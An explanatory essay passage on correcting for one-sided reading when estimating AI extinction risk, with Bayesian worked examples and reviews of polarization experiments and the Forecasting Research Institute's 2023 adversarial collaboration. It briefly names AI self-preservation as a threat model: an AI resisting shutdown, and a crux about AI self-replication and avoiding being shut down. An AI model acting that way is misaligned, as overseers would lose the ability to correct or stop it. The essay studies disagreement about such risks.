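The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander distrusts clever arguments, at least in some fields. In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes caused by wandering planets. Alexander found Velikovsky convincing, then found his critics convincing, and kept changing his mind as he read further replies. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, so finding one convincing was very little evidence that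 it was right. He thinks most people are right to ignore arguments that they can't refute.

This policy makes some sense for Judith and Owen, since neither can check every step of a debate that involves computer science, economics and philosophy. But it applies to arguments they have already accepted as well as to new ones, so Judith can't use it to ignore Gyges's list while keeping what she learned from her course, and Owen can't use it to ignore the forum while keeping his colleagues' argument that a system trained to predict text will never have aims.

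The policy also needs a default view to fall back on. In ancient history, Alexander could fall back on what nearly all historians think, but researchers' estimates of AI risk vary so widely that deferring to experts doesn't favor either reader's view. Alexander also still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. Owen knows a lot about machine learning, so he has less justification than Judith for using it on technical questions.

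### The challenge to Judith and to Owen

Under Vavova's test, Judith has to set aside her view of AI and her readings, and ask how reliable the process behind that view was. The choice of readings, the people who dropped out and the like-minded discussions are all reasons to doubt that process, and would be even if AI were extremely dangerous.

She also has some independent reasons to trust it. She spent eight weeks on the question, while Owen's team never discussed it. Hyvärinen's criticism led to a correction, which is some evidence that people in AI safety respond to objections. Vavova allows for reasons like these. In her example, if Cohen had learned that Harvard had a spellbinding teacher and Oxford a dull one, he could reasonably have suspected that the Harvard students were the ones being influenced. But Judith has no comparable evidence that social pressure is stronger among engineers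 than among her friends, and Hyvärinen's relief at not being found out suggests that her friends may feel plenty of it.

Owen has to set aside his belief that the danger is tiny. He then finds that people who think the work could end in disaster tend to leave his profession, that he is paid to do that work, and that he has heard the opposing case mostly as a joke or a headline. He would have these reasons for doubt even if AI were perfectly safe. But he has also spent six years finding out how real systems fail, which makes him a better judge than Judith of claims about present systems. That experience helps much less with claims about systems far more capable than any he has repaired, and those claims are why their estimates differ.

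Both of them therefore have reason to be less confident that someone who knew all the arguments would end up close to their own figure. Being less confident can't mean moving their estimates towards 50%, since Judith is nearly there and Owen would have to multiply his by fifty. Suppose each is 80% sure that their own figure is the one the full set of arguments supports. The figures are so far apart that at most one of them can be right. If each person lowers that confidence to 40%, either could be right, and there is a 20% chance that the arguments support some other figure.

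That change doesn't favour Judith or Owen. In Vavova's experiment, half of the participants watched an ordinary video, and those who then found the data convincing may have read it correctly. They should lose confidence too, because they can't tell which video they saw. Judith may likewise have been right to find her readings convincing, so Owen would be wrong to treat her new doubts as evidence for his own view. If he tells her that she only worries about AI because of her course, she can reply that he only dismisses the risk because of his job. Both would then have a reason to read more.

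## How large should the correction be?

Judith and Owen both have reason to trust their estimates less. How much less depends on how strongly their diets favoured one side and on how much they haven't read. Probability theory can use these two factors to produce a corrected figure. Both have been reading evidence that someone or something selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. This is usually called filtered evidence, as in LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence*.

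### Three heads out of ten

The best-known informal treatment is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the book that Soares presented at Harvard, is a leading advocate of the case for doom, and his essay offers a way to discount one-sided cases. He imagines a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though nobody knows which side. He tosses it ten times, reports only that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads, and asks how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

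Almost any answer could be right, depending on why he reported those three tosses. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Zack M. Davis, 2019) works out two cases in which the report is true and identically worded. If the reporter chose those tosses without regard to how they landed, each head has a likelihood ratio of 2, and three heads give odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven tosses must have been tails, and three heads and seven tails give odds of 1 to 16, or 6%.

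Yudkowsky concludes that a listener should update on how a speaker chose what to say, as well as on what the speaker said. He applies this to the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another, revealing an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, switching to the last door wins two times in three. If he always opens door 2 and it happens to be empty, the other two doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If he opens a door only when the contestant has found the prize, switching always loses.

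A listener can take a report at face value exactly when they were equally likely to get it in every situation the report leaves open. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, and *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) shows that it seldom holds. It fails in the usual Monty Hall problem. If the contestant picks door 1 and the prize is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, but if the prize is behind door 1, he opens door 3 only half the time.

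Sometimes no honest speaker could meet the condition. In an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), someone rolls a die and reports either "one to four" or "three to six". A 1 or 2 forces the first report and a 5 or 6 forces the second, but a 3 or 4 allows either. If the speaker chooses at random when both are allowed, anyone who hears "one to four" should think a 3 half as likely as a 1. If the speaker always chooses "one to four", then "three to six" can only mean 5 or 6.

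For Judith, the condition means that a text suggesting AI is safe must have been as likely to reach her as one suggesting it is dangerous.

### Adding the unread items to Bayes' rule

In this invented example, Judith again starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and there are exactly twenty independent considerations. If a catastrophe is coming, each has a two-thirds chance of pointing to danger and a one-third chance of pointing to safety. If no catastrophe is coming, those chances are reversed. Judith has read ten of the twenty, and eight of those point to danger and two to safety.

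Each danger item has a likelihood ratio of 2 and each safety item a ratio of ½. Taken at face value, the ten items have a combined ratio of 2⁸ × (½)² = 64, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 64 to 9, a probability of 88%.

Now suppose her diet lets through 80% of danger items and 20% of safety items. This doesn't change how she should weigh the items she has read. A danger item had an 80% chance of reaching her whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so the 80% cancels out of the ratio. The whole correction comes from the ten items she hasn't read, because an unread item is more likely to point to safety.

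| An item that… | If a catastrophe is coming | If not |
|---|---|---|
| points to danger and doesn't reach her | 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.13 | 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.07 |
| points to safety and doesn't reach her | 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.27 | 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.53 |
| doesn't reach her, either way | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Each unread item therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 2/3. Bayes' rule now has three factors:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for the items read × ratio for the items not read

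= 1/9 × 64 × (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 11%

One unread item makes little difference, but the ratios for ten multiply to about 1/58, which cancels nearly everything Judith learned from the ten she read. With a milder filter, which lets through 60% of danger items and 40% of safety items, each unread item has a ratio of 7/8, and her probability should be 65%.

Owen also starts at 10%, but he has read the opposite mix, two danger items and eight safety items. Taking them at face value would put him at 0.17%. If his diet lets through 80% of safety items and 20% of danger items, each item he hasn't read has a ratio of 3/2, and his corrected estimate is 9%.

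If Judith and Owen read different halves of the same twenty items, ten items point each way and the right answer is exactly 10%. Judith's 11% and Owen's 9% are both close, although neither has seen the other's half. They could also have reached 10% by comparing notes. As Yudkowsky describes it, the theory behind adversarial courts is that prosecution and defence between them have a motive to bring out every piece of evidence. He adds that two biased advocates work nearly as well as one honest inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but that real questions often have more.

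Many people leave out the third factor even when they know exactly how the filter works. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, paid participants to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess. If fewer than three agreed, it also showed enough of the others to make three. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

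Suppose the first number is 130 and the others are 110, 110, 130, 150 and 50. A participant who guesses "above" sees every number except the 50, and those five average 126. Anyone who remembers that the missing number must be below 100 can count it as 70, the middle of the low values, and answer 117. The true average is 113. Enke found that a substantial share of participants averaged only the numbers on the screen. A short reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half, which suggests that they had often not thought about the missing numbers.

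### How strong the filter has to be

The calculation so far depends on the number of unread considerations, which real readers don't know and would find hard to estimate. A second method doesn't require this number. Suppose the pool is very large and Judith would have stopped after ten items regardless of their content. Under the strong filter, 8/9 of the items reaching her would point to danger if a catastrophe is coming, and 2/3 would if it isn't. A danger item therefore has a ratio of 8/9 ÷ 2/3 = 4/3 instead of 2, and a safety item has a ratio of 1/9 ÷ 1/3 = 1/3 instead of ½.

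Eight danger items and two safety items then multiply to 1.11, and Judith is at 11% again. (The two methods match exactly because she has read half the pool and the two pass rates add up to 100%. In other cases they can differ, since the first treats the number of items that reached her as evidence and the second does not.)

In the second method, only the ratio between the pass rates matters. A diet that lets through 8% of danger items and 2% of safety items needs the same correction as one that lets through 80% and 20%. The table shows the corrected estimates for filters of different strengths, assuming that each reader's diet favours the side they have heard more from.

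| How many times likelier a favoured item is to get through | Judith | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 88% | 0.17% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 43% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 11% | 9% |
| 10 | 3% | 32% |

Small changes near the top of the table have a large effect. If someone thinks their course was twice as likely to include a worrying text as a reassuring one, the 88% already falls by half. In the last row, Judith and Owen have changed places. If a diet lets through safety items at only a tenth of the rate of danger items, then two safety items in ten is surprisingly high and suggests that a great many exist. A reader who exaggerates the bias of their own sources in an effort to be fair can therefore overcorrect.

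### When the filter is uncertain too

Judith doesn't know how strong her filter was. Suppose she gives equal weight to no filter, the mild filter and the strong filter. The correct estimate is then 31%. This is lower than the average of the three estimates, 55%, because the mix of her reading is also evidence about the filter.

| Filter | Weight before counting | Estimate if this is the filter | Weight after counting |
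|---|---|---|---|
| None (50% and 50%) | 33% | 88% | 11% |
| Mild (60% and 40%) | 33% | 65% | 21% |
| Strong (80% and 20%) | 33% | 11% | 67% |

If a catastrophe is coming, most considerations point to danger even without a filter, so eight out of ten needs no explanation. If no catastrophe is coming, that sample is about 43 times more likely with the strong filter than with none. Judith started out thinking that no catastrophe was nine times more likely than a catastrophe, so she should now suspect that the strong filter produced her sample. Averaging the last two columns gives 31%.

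The same doubts about his own diet raise Owen's estimate from 0.17% to only 2.6%, because he started low and would expect to find many reassuring texts in a safe world even without a filter. The two readers' estimates are now closer but still differ by more than a factor of ten. To close the rest of the gap, they would have to find out more about their filters. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson similarly asked what the typical filters are for doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers.

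Misjudging how information was filtered can do more damage than the filtering itself. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand tosses will still produce about a hundred tails, enough for a reporter who chooses which tosses to report to convince a trusting listener that the coin favours tails. Similarly, the literature on AI risk is probably large enough to fill an eight-week course with sound readings on either side.

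Davis also explains why asking more people may not help. One reporter's reports will stand out if only she leaves out tails, but if a whole community rewards the same omissions, every member's reports will lean the same way, even if they are all trying to be honest. Judith can't measure her course's filter by checking with friends who took the same course.

In his model of such a community, people punish anyone who reports more than one unwelcome fact for every three welcome ones. The more a rule like this fixes the mix in advance, the less one can learn about the world from the mix. If Judith's organisers had always planned to assign eight worrying texts and two reassuring ones, and had plenty of both to choose from, the count has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave her estimate at 10%. She can learn only from how good the texts are.

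Davis proposes that people say openly how they filter information. By this standard, Gyges's openly one-sided list is easier to correct for than a course that looks balanced, because the list's readers know not to treat its seventeen-to-zero split as a count of the evidence.

### When a weak argument counts against its own conclusion

In the examples above, every argument on the same side is equally strong. Real arguments vary in strength, and advocates usually pick their best, so a reader can learn something from how strong that best argument is.

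In *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern models the true merit of a position as a number between 0 and 1, with individual arguments scattered around it. If a supporter picks an argument at random and it scores 0.55, the position's merit is probably about 0.55. If 0.55 is the score of the supporter's best argument, the others are worse and the position's merit is probably lower, so an argument that looks mildly favourable can be a reason to believe the position less.

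In a chat log in Gwern's notes, nshepperd works through an example. Arguments for a claim have an average quality of 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. A supporter presents four arguments with qualities of 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07, all above both averages. The first row below gives the ratio if the arguments are taken at face value, and nshepperd calculated the other two ratios.

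| Where the four arguments come from | Likelihood ratio | An estimate of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A random four | 2.34 | 21% |
| The best four of six | 1.29 | 13% |
| The best four of ten | 0.40 | 4% |

The same mechanism corrected Judith's estimate. If the supporter had ten arguments and showed the best four, each of the other six is no better than 1.07. Knowing only that about an argument gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.74, because mediocre arguments are more common when the claim is false. Two hidden arguments therefore weaken the case for the claim, and six make the evidence as a whole count against it.

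People do reason like this, but only about speakers they expect to show their best evidence. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) reports a test of this, using a game that 723 people completed. Participants judged whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, averaged more than five inches. A contestant who wanted them to say "longer" could see all the sticks and reveal one.

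A six-inch stick is slightly longer than average, so at face value it supports "longer". But two-thirds of the participants had said beforehand that a contestant would show the longest stick available. When the contestant showed these people only a weak stick, their average answer was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the evidence backfired. Participants who had not expected the longest stick first averaged 50.1.

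The inference fails if the speaker had no chance to give a better argument. Yudkowsky, replying to a commenter on his essay, wrote that a listener's belief should rise with each point a clever advocate makes, then drop sharply when the advocate says "Therefore" and stops, because the listener now knows that no more points are coming. Another commenter replied that belief can also fall earlier, if the advocate opens with bad arguments, and that if lightning strikes the advocate in mid-sentence, the silence afterwards means nothing. Anyone in Soares's audience who knew the schedule was tight should have read little into his stopping when he did.

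Another problem is that somebody else may have picked the argument. Judith's friends might pass around the silliest things that engineers say about AI risk. If she concludes that engineers have nothing better, she is mistaking her friends' selection of sceptical arguments for the sceptics' own. Owen makes the same mistake if he judges the case for catastrophe by one sentence a journalist quoted. In Gwern's notes, a former Mormon says he stayed in the church so long partly because the arguments against it were ridiculously bad.

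Gwern labels the essay's conclusion "unlikely", and in the chat he raised the main difficulty, which is that someone might choose to present only bad arguments. One of Yudkowsky's commenters described how an opponent could do this on purpose by posing as a supporter and arguing feebly. Before lowering an estimate because of a weak argument, a reader needs some assurance that the person who made it had better arguments to choose from and wanted to win.

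### Ten articles with one source

The example counted each of Judith's eight danger items separately because it assumed they were independent. If four of them are articles about a single laboratory report, she has five separate danger items and two safety items. Even with no filter, her estimate falls from 88% to 47%. With the strong filter and the second method, it falls from 11% to 5%.

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2017) shows how easily people count a shared source more than once. Participants estimated a hidden number from four equally reliable computer signals. In one round, the first group saw the signals 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. A second group saw the 12 directly, but got each of the other signals averaged with it: 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows that 10.5 is the average of 12 and another signal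 can work out that the other signal is 9. But averaging the second group's four numbers gives 9.88, because the 12 is included in all of them.

People tended either to undo the averaging correctly or to take the messages roughly at face value. The hidden number in that round was 10, so double counting happened to land closer, but over many rounds it produces estimates that swing too far towards the shared source. The error almost vanished when there were only two messages, and it became rare when participants saw the independent and overlapping versions side by side. So most of them could do the sums but didn't notice that they needed to.

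An AI laboratory often publishes a report that several journalists then combine with a quotation or an example of their own. If Judith discarded all but one of the articles, she would lose what the other journalists added. She should count the report once and then look for what each article adds to it, as the careful participants did when they recovered the 9 from the 10.5.

Repetition can also distort her estimate of the filter. If she judges how one-sided her diet is by counting articles, four versions of one alarming report will make the filter look more selective than it was. She should merge the copies before estimating the filter. Otherwise she will discount the same four articles twice, once for repetition and once for selection.

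### What the arithmetic leaves out

Arguments, unlike coin tosses, exist because somebody looked for them. If more people spend their careers looking for ways that AI could go wrong than for reasons it won't, more arguments for danger will exist, even in a safe world. The second method multiplies this filter by the one in the reader's diet. If people are twice as likely to discover a consideration when it points to danger, and Judith's course is twice as likely to assign it, the combined ratio is four, and her estimate should be 11% instead of 43%. Reading everything published would remove only the filter in her diet. In other fields the imbalance could run the other way, as when companies pay for research that shows their products are safe.

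The example also gives every argument a fixed strength that both readers accept. In practice, much of the disagreement is about strength. Judith might assign a ratio of 3 to the argument that a capable AI would resist being switched off, while Owen assigns it 1.1. Correcting for selection would not settle this difference, and selection may have helped cause it, since each of them has mostly heard the argument from people who had already judged it.

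Another objection would apply even to a reader with perfect information about the filter. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, considers a listener hearing statements from an honest speaker. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski gives the listener three modest-looking properties:

- She gives some probability to the speaker producing any list of statements that a computer program could generate.
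- She treats whatever the speaker claims as certainly true.
- The probabilities she gives to a statement and to its negation never add up to more than 100%.

Demski argues that the listener can't have all three, even if the speaker's rule is so simple that she can always predict the next statement. Roughly, if she trusts the speaker completely, her beliefs today should already account for everything the speaker will ever say. But knowing how to get from one statement to the next doesn't tell her whether a particular statement will ever appear, and for some rules no computation can settle that in general.

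Course organisers don't recite theorems endlessly, and Judith's two pass rates avoid the difficulty by leaving out almost everything about how people decide what to say. But Demski's argument is a reason to doubt that a more sophisticated formula could settle the size of the correction by itself. The calculation is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for producing a precise figure. In Judith's case, assuming a strong filter rather than a mild one changes the result by 54 percentage points.

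A reader could also use all this as an excuse to stop listening. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument because someone filtered it. People who are annoyed by an argument usually know their own side's best replies already, so they have no reason to imagine others they haven't heard. A filtered fact is still evidence, and even under the strong filter, one more danger item should raise Judith's estimate from 11% to 14%. One more safety item should lower it to 4%, because her diet usually filters such items out.

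That larger effect applies only to a safety item that reaches Judith in the ordinary way. If she goes looking for a sceptical essay, she will find one whether or not AI is dangerous, so its scepticism is no evidence either way. She has to read the essay and judge how good it is.

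## What happens when people read the other side?

If Judith works through Gyges's list and Owen reads the forum posts he has been skipping, each will find some of the considerations they had missed. In the invented example, comparing notes brought both of them to 10%. Real people who read, watch or discuss opposing material usually change their views much less than that, and some move further from the other side. The largest experiments are about American politics, but a few others have tested arguments about AI risk.

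### Twitter, Facebook and cable news

The most discouraging result comes from a Twitter experiment that the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues published in 2018. They paid American users to follow, for a month, an automated account that reposted messages from the other side's politicians, commentators and organisations. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, but that change could have been due to chance. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts this experiment with a Facebook experiment that had the opposite result.

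*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports a Facebook experiment. Levy, an economist, recruited 37,494 people through Facebook advertisements in early 2018 and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group was offered subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets, another was offered up to four conservative outlets, and a control group got no offer. Facebook's algorithm then selected which posts to show, and participants read or ignored them as usual.

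Levy (2024) reports in slides that 48% of people offered subscriptions to the opposing side's outlets subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of people offered subscriptions to their own side's outlets. About two months later, 17,635 people answered a follow-up survey. Their answers to twenty questions about issues then in the news showed no sign that the outlets' politics had affected their opinions.

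Hostility did fall. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, and most felt warmer towards their own. The gap between the two ratings was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered opposing outlets, or 0.96 degrees smaller after adjusting for those who ignored the offer. For comparison, the gap among Americans in general grew by between 3.8 and 10.5 degrees from 1996 to 2016. Levy estimates that a feed split evenly between the two sides, instead of the usual 17% from the opposing side, would shrink the gap by about 4 degrees. That estimate assumes that the effect keeps growing steadily with exposure to opposing news, well beyond the amount most participants saw.

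People dropped out of the control group at a different rate from the other two groups, so Levy compared the two groups that got offers with each other and not with the control group. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference between them came from opposing news calming people and how much came from friendly news agitating them.

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla exposed people to much more of the other side. They studied 763 viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, who typically watched it for about 14 hours a week (Fortune, 2022). Of these viewers, 92% called themselves Republicans and hardly any watched CNN (Columbia Journalism Review [CJR], 2022). Broockman and Kalla offered more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them regularly on what they had seen. This group averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week, or about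 25 hours over the month.

*Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of Broockman and Kalla's 2025 paper, reports that Fox viewers who watched CNN learned a good deal about the topics CNN covered. Their attitudes on those topics also became more moderate, whereas theories of motivated reasoning would suggest that they would become more entrenched. Broockman and Kalla attribute this to "partisan coverage filtering", in which a network reports or omits information according to whether it helps the network's own side, as Picot explains in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Many of the Fox viewers had apparently never heard the facts CNN reported, so their situation was closer to an epistemic bubble than to an echo chamber.

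The experiment may understate the effect of a complete switch. Truth or Fiction quotes Broockman and Kalla as saying they did not explicitly tell participants to stop watching Fox, so some may have watched both. But participants were paid by the hour and tested on the other side's case, and few readers have those incentives.

| Where | What people received | How much | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
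| Twitter | Posts by the other side's politicians, commentators and organisations | One account for a month | Republicans' opinions became more conservative |
| Facebook | Subscriptions to the other side's news outlets | Extra posts in an ordinary feed | Hostility fell slightly, and opinions did not change |
| Television | CNN, for regular Fox viewers | Nearly six hours a week for a month | Knowledge rose, and attitudes on the covered topics became more moderate |

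### Why the results differ

The Twitter and Facebook studies conflict partly because they use "polarization" for two different things. Bail and colleagues found a change in people's opinions about policy, while Levy found a change in how people felt about the other party. A Republican can come to dislike Democrats less without agreeing with them about anything. Levy measured both opinions and feelings in the Facebook study, and only feelings changed. A p(doom) is an opinion, so the lack of effect on opinions is more relevant to Judith and Owen. Reading each other's favourite authors might make them politer without changing their estimates.

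The choice of source probably matters too. Politicians often post to rally supporters, and a conservative who reads a month of such posts from liberals may learn mainly how much liberals dislike conservatives. News outlets also have partisan leanings, but much of what they publish is reporting. The political results suggest that someone who wanted Owen to take AI risk seriously would be safer sending him Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which Hyvärinen found credible, than having him follow the angriest people who post about doom. Nobody has compared the two, though.

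People offered opposing outlets on Facebook saw less of the other side than the Fox viewers, who watched CNN for hours. Half of the Facebook group subscribed to none of the opposing outlets. Those who did subscribe still saw fewer posts from them than people offered friendly outlets saw from theirs. They had accepted fewer subscriptions, they saw fewer posts of any kind, and Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show them posts from an opposing outlet they had subscribed to. None of these causes explains more than 40% of the difference.

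Even a lot of exposure to the other side would have changed little if the material had been familiar. The Fox viewers changed their views on topics where CNN told them something new. That fits the example of Anna, Ben and Chloe, who changed their estimates only because each had an argument the others hadn't heard. But the three experiments also used different people, platforms and years, so these explanations are only plausible.

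### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The most thorough test of opposing arguments about AI risk grew out of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 for experts and "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had four months of discussion and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

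Critics thought the tournament was a poor test. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for extinction risk from AI before the tournament, and that a couple of months, in which they also had to consider a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One participant, Peter McCluskey, said he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people considered recent AI progress hype, so he had no arguments ready for them.

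*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more contact. The project was an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree carry out together. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction at less than 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The institute found them partly through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

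Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a private forum and made forecasts on dozens of shorter-term questions. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Moderators steered most of these calls and stepped in when forum threads turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

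The sceptics also got more of the other side's material. They were supposed to start with Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no matching list of sceptical reading for the concerned group.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

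| Group | Median | Mean | Lowest and highest at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% → 0.12% | 0.54% → 0.46% | 0.0001% and 2% |
| Concerned | 25% → 20% | 28.4% → 23.8% | 2.4% and 55% |

The sceptics did not clearly move in either direction. Their median rose while their mean fell, and five raised their estimates while four lowered them, not counting one who raised an estimate only to correct a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs, but the sceptics' arguments were apparently not the main reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said that politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that did not meet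 the definition of catastrophe, and the last gave no reason.

In percentage points, the concerned group's median moved 250 times as far as the sceptics'. Odds give a fairer comparison, because evidence multiplies odds. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' odds rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter. A single piece of evidence could have produced the same change, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for the sceptics or 0.75 for the concerned group. Both shifts are smaller than the one produced by Anna's argument about competing companies, which was the weakest in the earlier example and had a ratio of 1.5.

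### Four possible causes of the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for why the groups still disagreed.

| Possible cause | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| The groups had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments | Moderate evidence against |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | Explains little of the gap |
| They expected different things to happen in the long run | Substantial evidence that the gap shrinks over a thousand years |
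| They had different worldviews that went beyond AI | Often connected to the disagreement |

A survey at the end of the project suggests that the two groups understood each other's arguments. It asked each participant for the three best arguments on each side, and the groups' lists mostly matched. For example, both groups listed the sceptical arguments that killing everyone is hard and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Both also listed the arguments for concern that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably do what people want and that competition could make developers careless.

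The match was incomplete. The sceptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI capable of causing extinction, but the concerned group's summary of the sceptical case did not list this argument separately. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them. The researchers, not the people whose views were summarised, judged how well the summaries matched.

Timing was one of the largest differences between the sceptics and the concerned group. Both groups were confident that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that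 AI would cause at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in wellbeing.

Owen's 1% and Judith's nearly 50% have no date, so they could start by agreeing on one. They would also need to word the outcome carefully. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that served their interests. The same reader thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than some extremely bad outcome, so a forecast of extinction alone would greatly understate that reader's concern.

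The differences in worldview are harder to settle by agreeing on definitions. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before they worried much.

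### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's views on the main dispute. They wanted questions that would be answered by 2030. For each promising idea, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if it were.

The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A yes would worry the sceptics, while a no would reassure the concerned group, since years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. In a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the estimates were 22.7 percentage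 points apart. Learning the answer would narrow that gap to 21.5 points on average, a reduction of about 5%.

That figure looks small partly because it is an average over both possible answers. Rosenberg and colleagues give two illustrations of how informative the better questions were to people in each group:

| Person | Estimate now | Chance that the answer is yes | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after a no |
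|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptical | 1% | 20% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

In each row, the average of the two later estimates, weighted by their chances, equals the present estimate, as the Bayesian rule requires. A yes would cut the concerned person's estimate by three-quarters, but a yes is unlikely. The same rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give themselves more than a 10% chance of later going above 1%, because their present estimate would then have to be above 0.1%.

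The two groups also needed different evidence to change their minds. The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about whether researchers would learn to align AI systems, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. AI's effect on the economy, a common topic in such debates, was not a strong crux for either group. If Judith sent Owen a list of results that would change her mind, most of them might not change his.

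One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the more likely reason is that people treat their peers' opinions as evidence, rather than that they want to fit in. That is reasonable if Judith's friends read things she doesn't. But if everyone in the group is waiting for the others to change their minds, a good argument from outside could fail to persuade any of them.

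### Checking the forecasts

Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030. Some questions from the larger 2022 tournament have already resolved, and the institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
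| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were also less worried about AI, underestimated it more. This gives someone like Owen a reason to distrust a low estimate of the risk if it depends on AI improving slowly. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, since the sceptics in the 2023 project expected very powerful AI by 2100 but still doubted that it would cause a catastrophe by then.

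Across all 38 of the tournament's questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as weapons and climate technology, the experts were only about as accurate as the other group. People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than people who did badly, so a good record on short-term questions doesn't yet help much in deciding whose p(doom) to trust.

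### Short arguments for the public and for experts

Few readers will spend 80 hours on an adversarial collaboration. AI Impacts tested the effect of reading one short argument in four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest. Respondents estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read and rated an argument, then estimated the risk again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes results that surprised the people who ran the polls.

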